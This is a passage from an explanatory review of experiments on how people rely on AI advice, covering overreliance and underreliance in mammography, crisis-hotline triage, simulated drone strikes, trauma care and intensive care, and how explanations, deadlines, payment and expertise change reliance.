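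An AI's misses are harder to notice than its false alarms, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. These professionals knew what a cancer looks like, so they presumably searched less carefully where the AI had marked nothing. However, the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

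People can also change their minds for both good and bad reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the AI. Residents who look again can learn from the AI and still reject its mistakes, but they lose that chance if they feel reassured and don't check.

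Regular use of AI may also weaken professionals' unaided skill. At four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI came into routine use. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still performed without it. Sánchez cautions that differences in the patients or the season might explain the drop. But if regular use of AI does weaken unaided skill, years of experience will become a less reliable sign that someone can catch the AI's errors.

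These findings do not show that professionals are worse off with AI, because radiologists, for example, can miss many of an AI's errors and still find more cancers overall if those errors are rare enough. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than in clinical use. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.0.

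### Students and lay participants in place of professionals

Experts are expensive and busy, so researchers often recruit students or online workers for tasks that professionals normally do. These participants are the right choice for studying how the public uses a medical chatbot, but a poor one for studying how radiologists use a scan reader, and not only because they make more errors.

In the ear study, two groups with the same accuracy responded differently to AI advice. Medical students and doctors with 6–10 years of experience both diagnosed 64% of the photographs correctly on their own. With advice, the students gave up 1.4 right answers for each one they kept, compared with 1.1 for the doctors. When only the AI was right, the students corrected about 48% of their wrong answers, compared with 57% for the doctors. A study that used the students in place of these doctors because their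 accuracy matched would therefore have exaggerated both overreliance and underreliance.

Students may also lack the self-knowledge to use advice selectively. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes 185 early-year medical students who had not yet started hospital placements. On average, AI improved their accuracy, most of all for those who had done worst without it. It made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they noticed that it had changed their answers but apparently did not know whether the answers had improved.

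A larger problem arises when researchers use students to test whether a factor other than expertise affects reliance. Medical students offered a bigger bonus may accept just as much wrong advice because they can't recognise the errors, while the same bonus might lead specialists to catch many more. Testing more students would not solve this problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how the bonus affects students.

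Studies of real professionals have the opposite weakness. They test the right people, but only a few of them: five very experienced radiologists, 34 senior doctors in the ear study and 11 doctors in the fracture study. Researchers also cannot randomly assign years of experience. Senior doctors differ from juniors in age, confidence, responsibilities and their reasons for staying in the job, and any of these could affect how they treat advice.

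One solution is to create expertise inside the experiment, as Harvey and Fischer did in 1997 by giving participants different amounts of training. Researchers could randomly assign people to 20 or 500 practice cases of an invented disease, then record each person's answer before and after right and wrong advice. This would show whether knowledge itself reduces overreliance. The participants would not have a specialist's accountability or habits, so researchers would also need a smaller study with practising doctors to test whether the effect holds at work.

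## Explanations under financial and time pressure

Software that labels scans could explain a label to a doctor who has too little time or knowledge to check it herself. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a highlighted route made mistakes easier to find. But an explanation takes time to read, and a convincing one may lead her to accept a wrong label that she would otherwise have questioned. She has more reason to study the explanation when the stakes are higher, but less time to do so under a deadline.

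### Hotel reviews under three payment rules

In 2025, researchers varied explanations and pressure in the same experiment. They asked 302 crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's verdict and then answered again. The AI was right half the time. Everyone worked under three payment rules:

| Condition | Right answer | Wrong answer | Time limit for the bonus |
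|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | gains $0.50 | no change | none |
| Payment pressure | gains $0.50 | loses $0.80 | none |
| Time pressure | gains $0.50 | no change | 30 seconds |

Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw highlighted words chosen by LIME, a method that estimates which parts of a text most influenced a model's prediction. A third group read an explanation from ChatGPT. The researchers had prompted ChatGPT to explain, in under 50 words, why the review was genuine or deceptive, depending on the AI's verdict, so its explanation supported the wrong answer when the verdict was wrong.

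The table shows how each kind of pressure changed RAIR and RSR, compared with the baseline for the same kind of explanation.

| Explanation | RAIR, payment pressure | RSR, payment pressure | RAIR, time pressure | RSR, time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | little change | lower | little change | lower |
| Highlighted words | higher | little change | lower | lower |
| Generated text | lower | lower | much lower | much lower |

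Without pressure, the generated text improved both measures. Financial pressure lowered RAIR to the level of people who saw no explanation, and time pressure lowered it further, to the level of people who saw highlighted words.

Even without pressure, people who saw highlighted words had a lower RAIR than people who saw no explanation. LIME sometimes marked words such as "is" as signs of a genuine review, whereas participants said they looked for typos, odd punctuation and specific details. Schemmer and colleagues found in 2023 that similar highlights raised RAIR in almost the same task, so the effect of highlights varies even between studies with similar tasks and the same type of participant.

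Under payment pressure, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but were hardly more accurate. Accuracy rose slightly without explanations and fell slightly with generated text. Under this payment rule, someone who was right half the time would lose an average of $0.15 per review, and breaking even would require about 62% accuracy. But several participants admitted that they were guessing. As the cost-benefit account predicts, raising the financial penalty for mistakes does little for people who can't recognise them.

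Under time pressure, participants took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 seconds without it. On average, they left a third of the permitted time unused. The researchers suspect anxiety about missing the bonus made people hurry more than necessary.

### Why both measures fell

RAIR and RSR both fell, which means that participants switched less often when the AI was right and more often when it was wrong, so they became worse at telling good advice from bad. The researchers conclude instead that stressed participants relied more on the AI. One participant did report just going along with its decision in the timed cases, but if people had simply followed more advice, RAIR would have risen while RSR fell.

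A short calculation shows what this does to accuracy. Suppose that people and the AI are each right half the time, independently, and that people keep any answer the AI confirms. In a quarter of cases both are right, so the final answer is right. In another quarter only the AI is right, and people correct a share of these equal to RAIR. In a third quarter only the person is right, and people keep a share equal to RSR. In the rest both are wrong. This gives

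final accuracy = (1 + RAIR + RSR) ÷ 4

Someone who always follows or always ignores this AI is right 50% of the time. If RAIR and RSR each fall by 0.1, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points.

The measured effects fit this formula. In the statistical models, pressure lowered RAIR by 0.022 (p = 0.078), RSR by 0.043 (p < 0.001) and accuracy by 0.016 (p = 0.007). The first two figures add up to 0.065, and a quarter of that is about 0.016, which matches the drop in accuracy.

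These models treat the three conditions as equal steps on one scale, with a single coefficient, so they can't show which kind of pressure caused the harm. They also have no term for combinations of explanation and pressure, so they did not test the sharp fall in the averages for generated text under time pressure.

Participants who trusted the AI more had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR, which means they switched to its answers less often. This is the opposite of what one would expect and suggests an error in the data or the coding, possibly a reversed trust scale.

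### Opposite conclusions in two versions of the paper

In a first version of the paper, from 2024, the same researchers concluded that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high, whether or not they see an explanation. They later changed the participants, the design and the analysis:

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 85 without explanations, 76 with them | 302 |
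| Kind of pressure | payment | payment and time |
| Comparison | apparently between different people | same people in all three conditions |
| Explanations | none or one kind | none, highlighted words or generated text |
| Analysis | simple linear regression | regression that allows for differences between individuals and controls for trust, attitudes to risk and demographics |

The first conclusion rested mainly on RSR. Across all 161 participants, higher stakes raised RSR by 0.03 (p < 0.05). RAIR fell by 0.02, which was not significant, and accuracy stayed at about 49%. Among the 76 people who saw explanations, higher stakes had no significant effect on any of the three measures.

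The size of the increase is also hard to interpret. RSR and RAIR were only about 0.07 and 0.08 at the lower stakes, and if the AI was again right half the time, the formula above would put accuracy at 29%, far below the reported 49%. The researchers probably calculated the two ratios differently in the first version, so readers can't compare the values directly.

The two versions conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The first tested only payment pressure, while the overall effect in the later version combines payment pressure with a deadline, and the deadline did more harm. Their results still differ for people who saw no explanation, whose RSR fell under payment pressure in the later version.

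The later version deserves more weight because it has more participants and compares the same people across conditions. However, this design could have let hurried habits carry over if participants moved from timed reviews to untimed ones. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked against a clock kept hurrying after it was gone. The later results remove most of the support for the claim that payment pressure improves reliance, but they do not show that it always worsens reliance.

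### Easy and hard decisions

Highlighting the words that influenced an AI's prediction may help people only when they could already answer the question themselves. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, without adding financial or time pressure. In June 2023, 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They saw the AI's prediction from the start, and 97 of them also saw the influential words highlighted. Each participant judged 19 biographies with the AI's help, and the AI was wrong on 5 of them.

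The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. Difficulty is 0 if everyone chose the same answer and 0.5 if 60% chose the most popular one. If people guessed randomly among five professions, each profession would get about 20% of the answers, and difficulty would be 1.

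People followed the AI's wrong predictions much more often on difficult biographies. Highlighting words reduced this overreliance when biographies were easy, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.039 for the interaction). The published odds ratios imply that the benefit disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5 and that highlighting increased overreliance beyond that point. The evidence for that increase is thin, because the hardest biography had a difficulty of only 0.66. The interaction was no longer significant when the researchers measured correct answers instead of agreement with the AI (p = 0.118).

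Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether people can verify the AI's answer. Suppose the AI labels a surgeon's biography as a professor's and highlights the words "university" and "students". A reader who is sure the biography describes a surgeon can see that these words are weak evidence, but someone unsure which of the two professions it describes may decide based on them.

In the maze experiments, a highlighted route helped most on the hardest mazes, but those mazes were hard for a different reason. A large maze takes a long time to search, though anyone who follows the highlighted route can see whether it crosses a wall. An ambiguous biography is hard because the evidence supports more than one answer, and highlighting some of that evidence doesn't settle which is right. A task that requires expertise can create the same problem. Zhang and colleagues cite 2021 experiments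 by Wang and Yin in which explanations of this kind improved reliance on a task participants knew more about, but not on one they knew less about.

Time pressure could therefore remove the benefit of an explanation even if people still read it. In the experiments with alien patients and reasoning puzzles, deadlines made people less accurate when they worked alone. If a hurried reader is no longer sure that the biography describes a surgeon, a decision that was easy is now hard for her.

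### Mental workload and heatmaps

A second experiment measured difficulty from brain activity. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* by Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), participants wore a cap that recorded electrical signals from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They identified objects in 240 distorted photographs, choosing from four options. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, which was right 80% of the time, and could change their own. For half of the photographs, a heatmap also showed which area had influenced the AI.

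The researchers used EEG signals recorded during each first answer to classify the decision as low or high workload. For photographs they had previously rated as easy or hard, this classification matched the rating 79% of the time.

Participants were much less likely to keep their right answers when the AI was wrong (RSR) under high workload than under low workload (odds ratio 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). For someone who keeps 90% of their right answers under low workload, an odds ratio of 0.10 would mean keeping only about 47% under high workload. How often participants corrected their wrong answers when the AI was right (RAIR) did not change significantly. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone under low workload, but less accurate than the AI alone under high workload.

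However, the formula for RSR exaggerates this difference. Zhang and colleagues also counted it as overreliance when someone switched from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer from the AI. They left out cases where the person kept a wrong first answer, so including the switches could only lower RSR. Suppose a participant's first answer is right on 10 photographs that the AI gets wrong, and she keeps 7 of those answers. Her usual RSR is 0.7. If she also switches from a wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer on 5 other photographs, her modified RSR is 7 ÷ 15, or 0.47. People give more wrong first answers on hard photographs, which lowers the modified measure even if they keep their right answers just as often.

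Heatmaps had no significant effect on RSR under either workload. Their effect on RAIR is less clear, because the paper gives the same odds ratio, confidence interval and p value for both measures, which is probably a copying error. Heatmaps would be unlikely to reveal many mistakes anyway, because an AI that labels a cat as a dog may still have based its answer on the part of the image showing the animal, so the heatmap seems reasonable.

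Everyone had six seconds for each answer, so the experiment did not vary time pressure. The researchers excluded people with more than ten missing responses, and only 34 of the 45 recruits remained. The results may therefore leave out those who found the pace hardest.

### Explanations that people barely read

Explanations can't help people who don't read them, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) suggests that this is common. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 11 of 15 cases. To identify inattentive participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one case's explanation to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed or ignored the instruction.

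These participants were not simply careless. Accuracy among the 283 people analysed rose from 65.5% alone to 72.3% with the AI, and those who took under two seconds over their final answer were no less accurate than those who took longer. The hidden instruction always appeared in the easiest case in the set, and only when the AI had confirmed the participant's first choice, so people had little reason to read why the AI agreed with them.

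Reading times across the whole experiment support this. People spent 54% as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Skipping the explanation when the AI agrees saves time, but people may then miss evidence that they and the AI have made the same mistake. RAIR and RSR leave out those cases, so neither ratio would show the harm.

The format of the explanations mattered when the AI disagreed, even though they all showed how much each fact about the student had influenced the prediction.

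| Format | Time on the final decision, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching to the AI's answer, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted data | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

The 95% confidence interval for text runs from 2.0 to 21.7, so the size of its effect is very uncertain. The effect was also much weaker among people with previous experience of AI.

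Text explanations changed people's minds but did not help inexperienced participants decide when to switch to the AI's answer. These participants switched in 76.7% of cases where only the AI was right and 73.3% of cases where only they were right. Their RAIR of 0.767 and RSR of 0.267 add up to 1.03, barely better than the 1 expected from switching at random. People with AI experience switched in 51.1% and 36.9% of such cases, for a sum of 1.14. They were somewhat better at distinguishing good advice from bad, but missed almost half of the AI's corrections.

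Spillner and colleagues did not impose a deadline, but their results suggest that people under one might first skip explanations that confirm what they think, since they already spend little time on these. The text took the longest to consider, so it would be the hardest to fit into a short time limit.

### Easier checking or stronger persuasion

Even a neutrally worded explanation can make people follow AI advice more often. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o predict students' results or people's incomes and write explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each of the 320 participants saw predictions with one of these styles of explanation or with none. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI more often with neutral explanations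 than with none (p = 0.03). Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

People took longest to answer after reading extremely persuasive text, even though timing started only once the full text had appeared. They did not follow the AI more often than people who read neutral text. When people are in a hurry, such an explanation would take up time without helping them choose.

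Other details can also persuade people without helping them check the AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed photographs and specifications separately before combining the results. Participants followed its advice more when they saw that the two assessments agreed. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which means agreement was not a sign of accuracy in this experiment.

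An explanation makes AI advice easier to check if it would look different when the advice is wrong and if the person can quickly notice the difference. The highlighted route in a maze meets both conditions. A paragraph written to defend whatever answer the AI gave fails the first. A heatmap or a list of influential words may meet both for someone who knows the subject well, but neither for a beginner.

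Novices can still benefit from explanations of correct advice, though they may not recognise a bad explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studied tutoring decisions, reports that explanations sometimes improved performance, particularly among novices.

The type of explanation matters more when there is a deadline. Suppose that a doctor needs 40 seconds to check whether a lung shadow is harmless. The software could show her an earlier scan in which the shadow was the same size, or a paragraph about the typical features of harmless scars. The times in this example are invented.

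| What she sees with the label | Reading or viewing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| The earlier scan | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s |
| The paragraph | 15 s | 40 s | 55 s |

With a minute, she can check the label in all three cases, but with 30 seconds she can check it only if she sees the earlier scan. Reading the paragraph would take half her time and might leave her more confident in a label she hasn't checked.

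The hotel-review experiment did not include an explanation like the earlier scan, so its results can't show that pressure makes every explanation less useful. Researchers could use the mazes again and give people either the highlighted route or the written directions, with and without a deadline, at low and high pay. If ease of checking is what matters, the highlighted route should reduce overreliance most when time is short, as long as people still have time to follow it. Higher pay should also reduce overreliance more among people who see the highlighted route than among those who have to work through the directions.

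## Emergencies, where all three variables are present

When a badly injured child arrives at a hospital, the stakes are high, the decisions require expertise and the doctors have only minutes. Researchers who simulate such emergencies usually vary at most one of these three variables.

| Simulated task | Participants' training | Time to decide | What else varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a mental health crisis | clinicians and non-experts | no reported deadline | bias and wording of the advice |
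| Approve drone strikes (Belgium) | military only | 4 or 15 seconds | AI or no AI, moral conflict |
| Approve drone strikes (United States) | students and online adults | unlimited | the robot's agreement and appearance |
| Treat injured children | trauma professionals | one fixed limit | kind of AI support |
| Choose drug doses in intensive care | junior and senior doctors | unlimited | safe or unsafe advice |

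None of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping the rest of the task the same, so they can't show how stakes affect reliance.

### Sending the police or medical help

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health crisis. Participants could send medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the call summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

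Some participants had no AI advice. Others saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained either to treat all the men alike or to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice either told participants whom to call (prescriptive) or only flagged a risk of violence (descriptive).

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men. Both groups did when given biased prescriptive advice, with the odds of a call about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men in each group. Biased flags produced no significant disparity.

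The next table shows how much a suggestion to call the police, or a flag for violence, multiplied the odds that participants called them.

| | Prescriptive, unbiased | Prescriptive, biased | Descriptive, unbiased | Descriptive, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 2.82 means that someone who would otherwise call the police 30% of the time would call them about 55% of the time. Clinicians followed the biased prescriptive advice somewhat less than non-experts did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their training may not have helped much because judging whether a stranger will turn violent is not strictly a medical decision.

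The flags seem to have worked mainly by making people use the advice less. Non-experts ignored both the unbiased and the biased flags, and so lost any help a good model could have given them. Clinicians followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones, which is closer to the ideal. By a rough calculation, though, the difference between those two ratios is only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). Adam and colleagues suggest clinicians noticed that the biased model recommended calling the police unreasonably often.

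The experiment did not score any response as right or wrong, so it measures how much advice influenced people, not whether they relied on it too much. Participants were not rushed, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished the survey in under five minutes. People who see a flag still have to work out what to do, which takes time, so flags might protect them less under a deadline.

### Drone strikes with four seconds to decide

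Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) varied the deadline in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. At the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, 36 cadets and officers played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack. Some attacks were clearly justified and others clearly wrong. In the "moral" trials, an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation.

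The researchers expected the shorter limit to increase reliance on the AI, but they report that only the type of trial significantly affected how often participants attacked. Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 2% of the clearly wrong ones and 60% of the moral ones. They felt less responsible with AI than without it (an average of 69 versus 75 on a scale from −100 to 100), and less responsible with the shorter limit than with the longer one (71 versus 73).

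The share of attacks can't show whether people followed the AI. Suppose an officer working alone attacks in 60 of 100 moral trials, and the AI recommends attacking in 60 trials, only some of which are the same. If he copies every recommendation, he still attacks 60 times. To measure reliance, the researchers would have to compare each decision with the recommendation for that trial. The published statistics also imply that the analysis of attacks included only about 28 people.

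Salatino and colleagues suggest that feeling less responsible under time pressure may go with overreliance. Participants felt less responsible with AI, which fits the idea that people share blame with an adviser, but the experiment can't show whether those who felt less responsible also followed more advice.

Their paper summarises two earlier experiments that come closer to measuring reliance. In 2022, Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, and participants with a decision aid agreed with many of its mistakes. In 2024, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to assign unmanned vehicles to missions with automated advice, and participants caught fewer of its errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Both results fit the view that deadlines make errors harder to catch. But in the luggage task, time pressure hurt performance both with and without the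 aid, so at least part of the harm came from the deadline itself.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, also simulated drone strikes, but let people take as long as they liked to answer. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make the task feel serious, the researchers had first shown them images of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

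| | 135 students | 423 online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A robot that picks at random is right half the time overall, but only 28% of the time when it disagrees with people who are right 72% of the time. If the students' first answers were as accurate in these trials as in the others, their RAIR was about 0.72 and their RSR about 0.47. They were slightly better than chance at knowing when to switch, yet they gave up more than half of the right answers that the robot disagreed with.

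The same calculation for the online adults gives 0.62 and 0.30, which would mean they switched more readily when they had been right. The paper's statistical model shows the opposite, so their first answers in these trials may have been more accurate than 65%.

Participants had some reason to switch. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and they never learned who had been right. The online adults rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The robot warned participants that it could make mistakes, but they could not have known that it was guessing. The experiment therefore shows that people can place a lot of trust in an unfamiliar machine, even in a scenario about killing.

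Nobody did the same task with trivial stakes, so the study does not show that the story caused the overreliance. The nearest comparison is between the two kinds of error. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they resisted the robot more when agreeing with it could lead to a killing.

### Military training

Military training may help people judge advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were similar in age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely to misjudge the advice, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

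This seems to conflict with the hotline experiment, where clinicians were about as easily swayed as non-experts. One difference is that cadets study both military decisions and AI, whereas the clinicians were deciding something outside their main training. But Kahn and colleagues can't show that training caused the difference between cadets and the public, because cadets chose a military career, only 45% of those invited completed the survey, and the public had answered in an earlier study.

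Trained people in a real emergency can also reject good advice. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Experience may change the effect of time pressure. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) argue that experts develop quick rules that often work well when information is incomplete. They recommend that teams rehearse routines for working with AI before an emergency. Their guidelines come from earlier research and expert workshops, so researchers still need to test whether rehearsal helps people reject wrong advice.

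### Trauma doctors and a countdown clock

In a simulation of trauma care, professionals mostly kept their own answers. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 doctors and other trained providers on 12 cases based on real injured children. Participants heard a report that lasted 91 seconds on average, and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide which treatments the child needed, including blood transfusion and neurosurgery. In some cases, a simulated AI displayed the main findings during the report. In others, it also recommended treatments at the end, and 9 of its 12 recommendations were right.

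The odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high when participants saw the AI's findings and recommendations as when they had no AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The recommendations can't explain all of this gain, because answers that participants settled before the recommendations appeared were already right 64% of the time, compared with 56% for answers settled in the same period without AI. People who were shown only the findings had the same display during that period but got 55% right, so chance or differences between cases may account for part of the gain.

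The counts of changed answers allow a calculation of both reliance ratios:

- Participants had first answered wrongly and then saw a right recommendation in 66 decisions. They switched in 15, for an RAIR of 0.23.
- They had first answered correctly and then saw a wrong recommendation in 31 decisions. They kept their answer in 29, for an RSR of 0.94.

In another third of the decisions, participants moved on before the recommendation appeared. The main problem was therefore underreliance, which we would expect from Cao and colleagues' results when people decide first and then run short of time. But everyone had the same time limit, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have switched more often with longer to think.

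Software could instead start helping before an emergency. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 professional pilots to choose another airport when they could not reach their destination. One version of the software recommended airports once an emergency began. Another pointed out possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, and a third did both. Pilots decided faster with the combined version, perhaps because they had begun to compare airports before they needed one. The researchers tested the effects of the type of support, but not those of the emergency or the pilots' training.

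### How deadlines affect professionals without AI

Two clinical studies show how time limits affect medical decisions, though neither measured reliance on AI. *The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) gave 60 multiple-choice cases, 20 of them with a time limit, to 24 residents in obstetrics and gynaecology and to eight language models from 2024, since replaced.

| | No time limit | Time limit |
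|---|---|---|
| Residents | 73.2% | 49.6% |
| Language models | 76.9% | 67.5% |
| Models' lead | 3.7 points | 17.9 points |

A deadline should not affect a language model's performance, so the models' lower score on the timed cases suggests that those cases were harder. To allow for this, Martinelli and colleagues multiplied the residents' timed score by 1.139, the ratio of the models' two scores, which gives 56.5%. They thereby attributed the models' entire decline to difficulty. On this estimate, the deadline itself lowered the residents' score by about 17 points instead of 24.

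With or without the adjustment, the models' lead grew under the time limit, as the AI's did in the alien and puzzle experiments, and the right amount of reliance can grow with it. Suppose a resident can't tell which of a model's answers are wrong. On 100 timed cases, she would make about 50 errors alone and about 33 by copying the model, even though copying gives her an overreliance rate of 100%. Without a time limit, copying would prevent only about four errors, and even a modest ability to spot the model's mistakes could make checking worthwhile.

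The right amount of reliance also depends on training. First-year residents did much worse than the three best models, while fifth-year residents did about as well, so a senior resident has less to gain from copying a model's answers. The paper also estimates how much AI would improve each year's performance, but its methods don't describe any test in which residents saw those answers.

Like the chatbot that essay writers received late, a search engine helps less when people have little time to use it. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) asked 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses to answer 16 clinical questions. The participants answered first from their own knowledge and then with a search engine for medical papers, which they could use for 3, 6 or 9 minutes per question.

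| Time pressure participants felt | Right without searching | Right after searching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 points |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 points |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 points |

People who felt rushed also abandoned right answers more often and corrected wrong ones less often. But the table groups answers by how rushed people felt, not by how much time they had, so some of the difference may come from harder questions. A hard question can make nine minutes feel short, and the answers in the high-pressure group were already less accurate before anyone searched.

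An AI recommendation takes less time to read than a medical paper, so a deadline might reduce its usefulness less. But it also gives the doctor less evidence for checking whether it is right.

### What simulated emergencies leave out

Simulations put no lives at risk, and participants don't have to defend their decisions to a patient's family, a court or a commanding officer. Such accountability could increase or decrease reliance. A doctor who will have to justify her decision may check the AI more carefully, or she may follow it because overruling it would be harder to defend if the outcome were bad. Mastrianni and colleagues call for clear policies on who is responsible and liable when providers use such tools. Researchers could give participants different policies and measure whether their reliance changes.

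Most simulations also leave out colleagues. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) included one by having a researcher play the nurse in a mock ward with working monitors and a mannequin. The 38 doctors chose drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and then saw an AI's recommendation. They said that if the software were about to give the doses automatically, they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones.

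The doctors could also ask for a second opinion. Juniors did so 70% of the time and seniors 28%. With these requests included, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. A junior doctor who knows when to ask for help may therefore be safer than her own knowledge suggests. But colleagues can also do harm. The nurse, who was following a script, persuaded two junior doctors to accept unsafe advice.

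These figures probably overstate how well doctors spot unsafe doses. The unsafe doses were extreme, which made them easier to spot, and there was no time pressure. In a real emergency, the senior doctor may also be busy with another patient. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their mock ward could not reproduce the competing demands of intensive care, or the way one treatment decision leads to the next.

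Repeated use is even harder to simulate. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then faced an imaginary choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human moved towards that option. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 changed their answer again. The advice clearly influenced the cadets, but the study had no comparison group of cadets new to their adviser, so we can't tell whether three months together increased that influence. The dilemma also had no right answer, so changing an answer was neither overreliance nor appropriate reliance.

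Months of use could teach people where an AI fails, or lead them to stop checking its advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that few mentioned loss of skill from relying on AI and none systematically tracked it over time.

As in the mammogram experiment, the AI made errors far more often in these simulations than a deployed system should. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more overreliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A doctor who has seen the software get hundreds of cases right may be less prepared to catch its next mistake than a volunteer who sees it make three mistakes in an hour.
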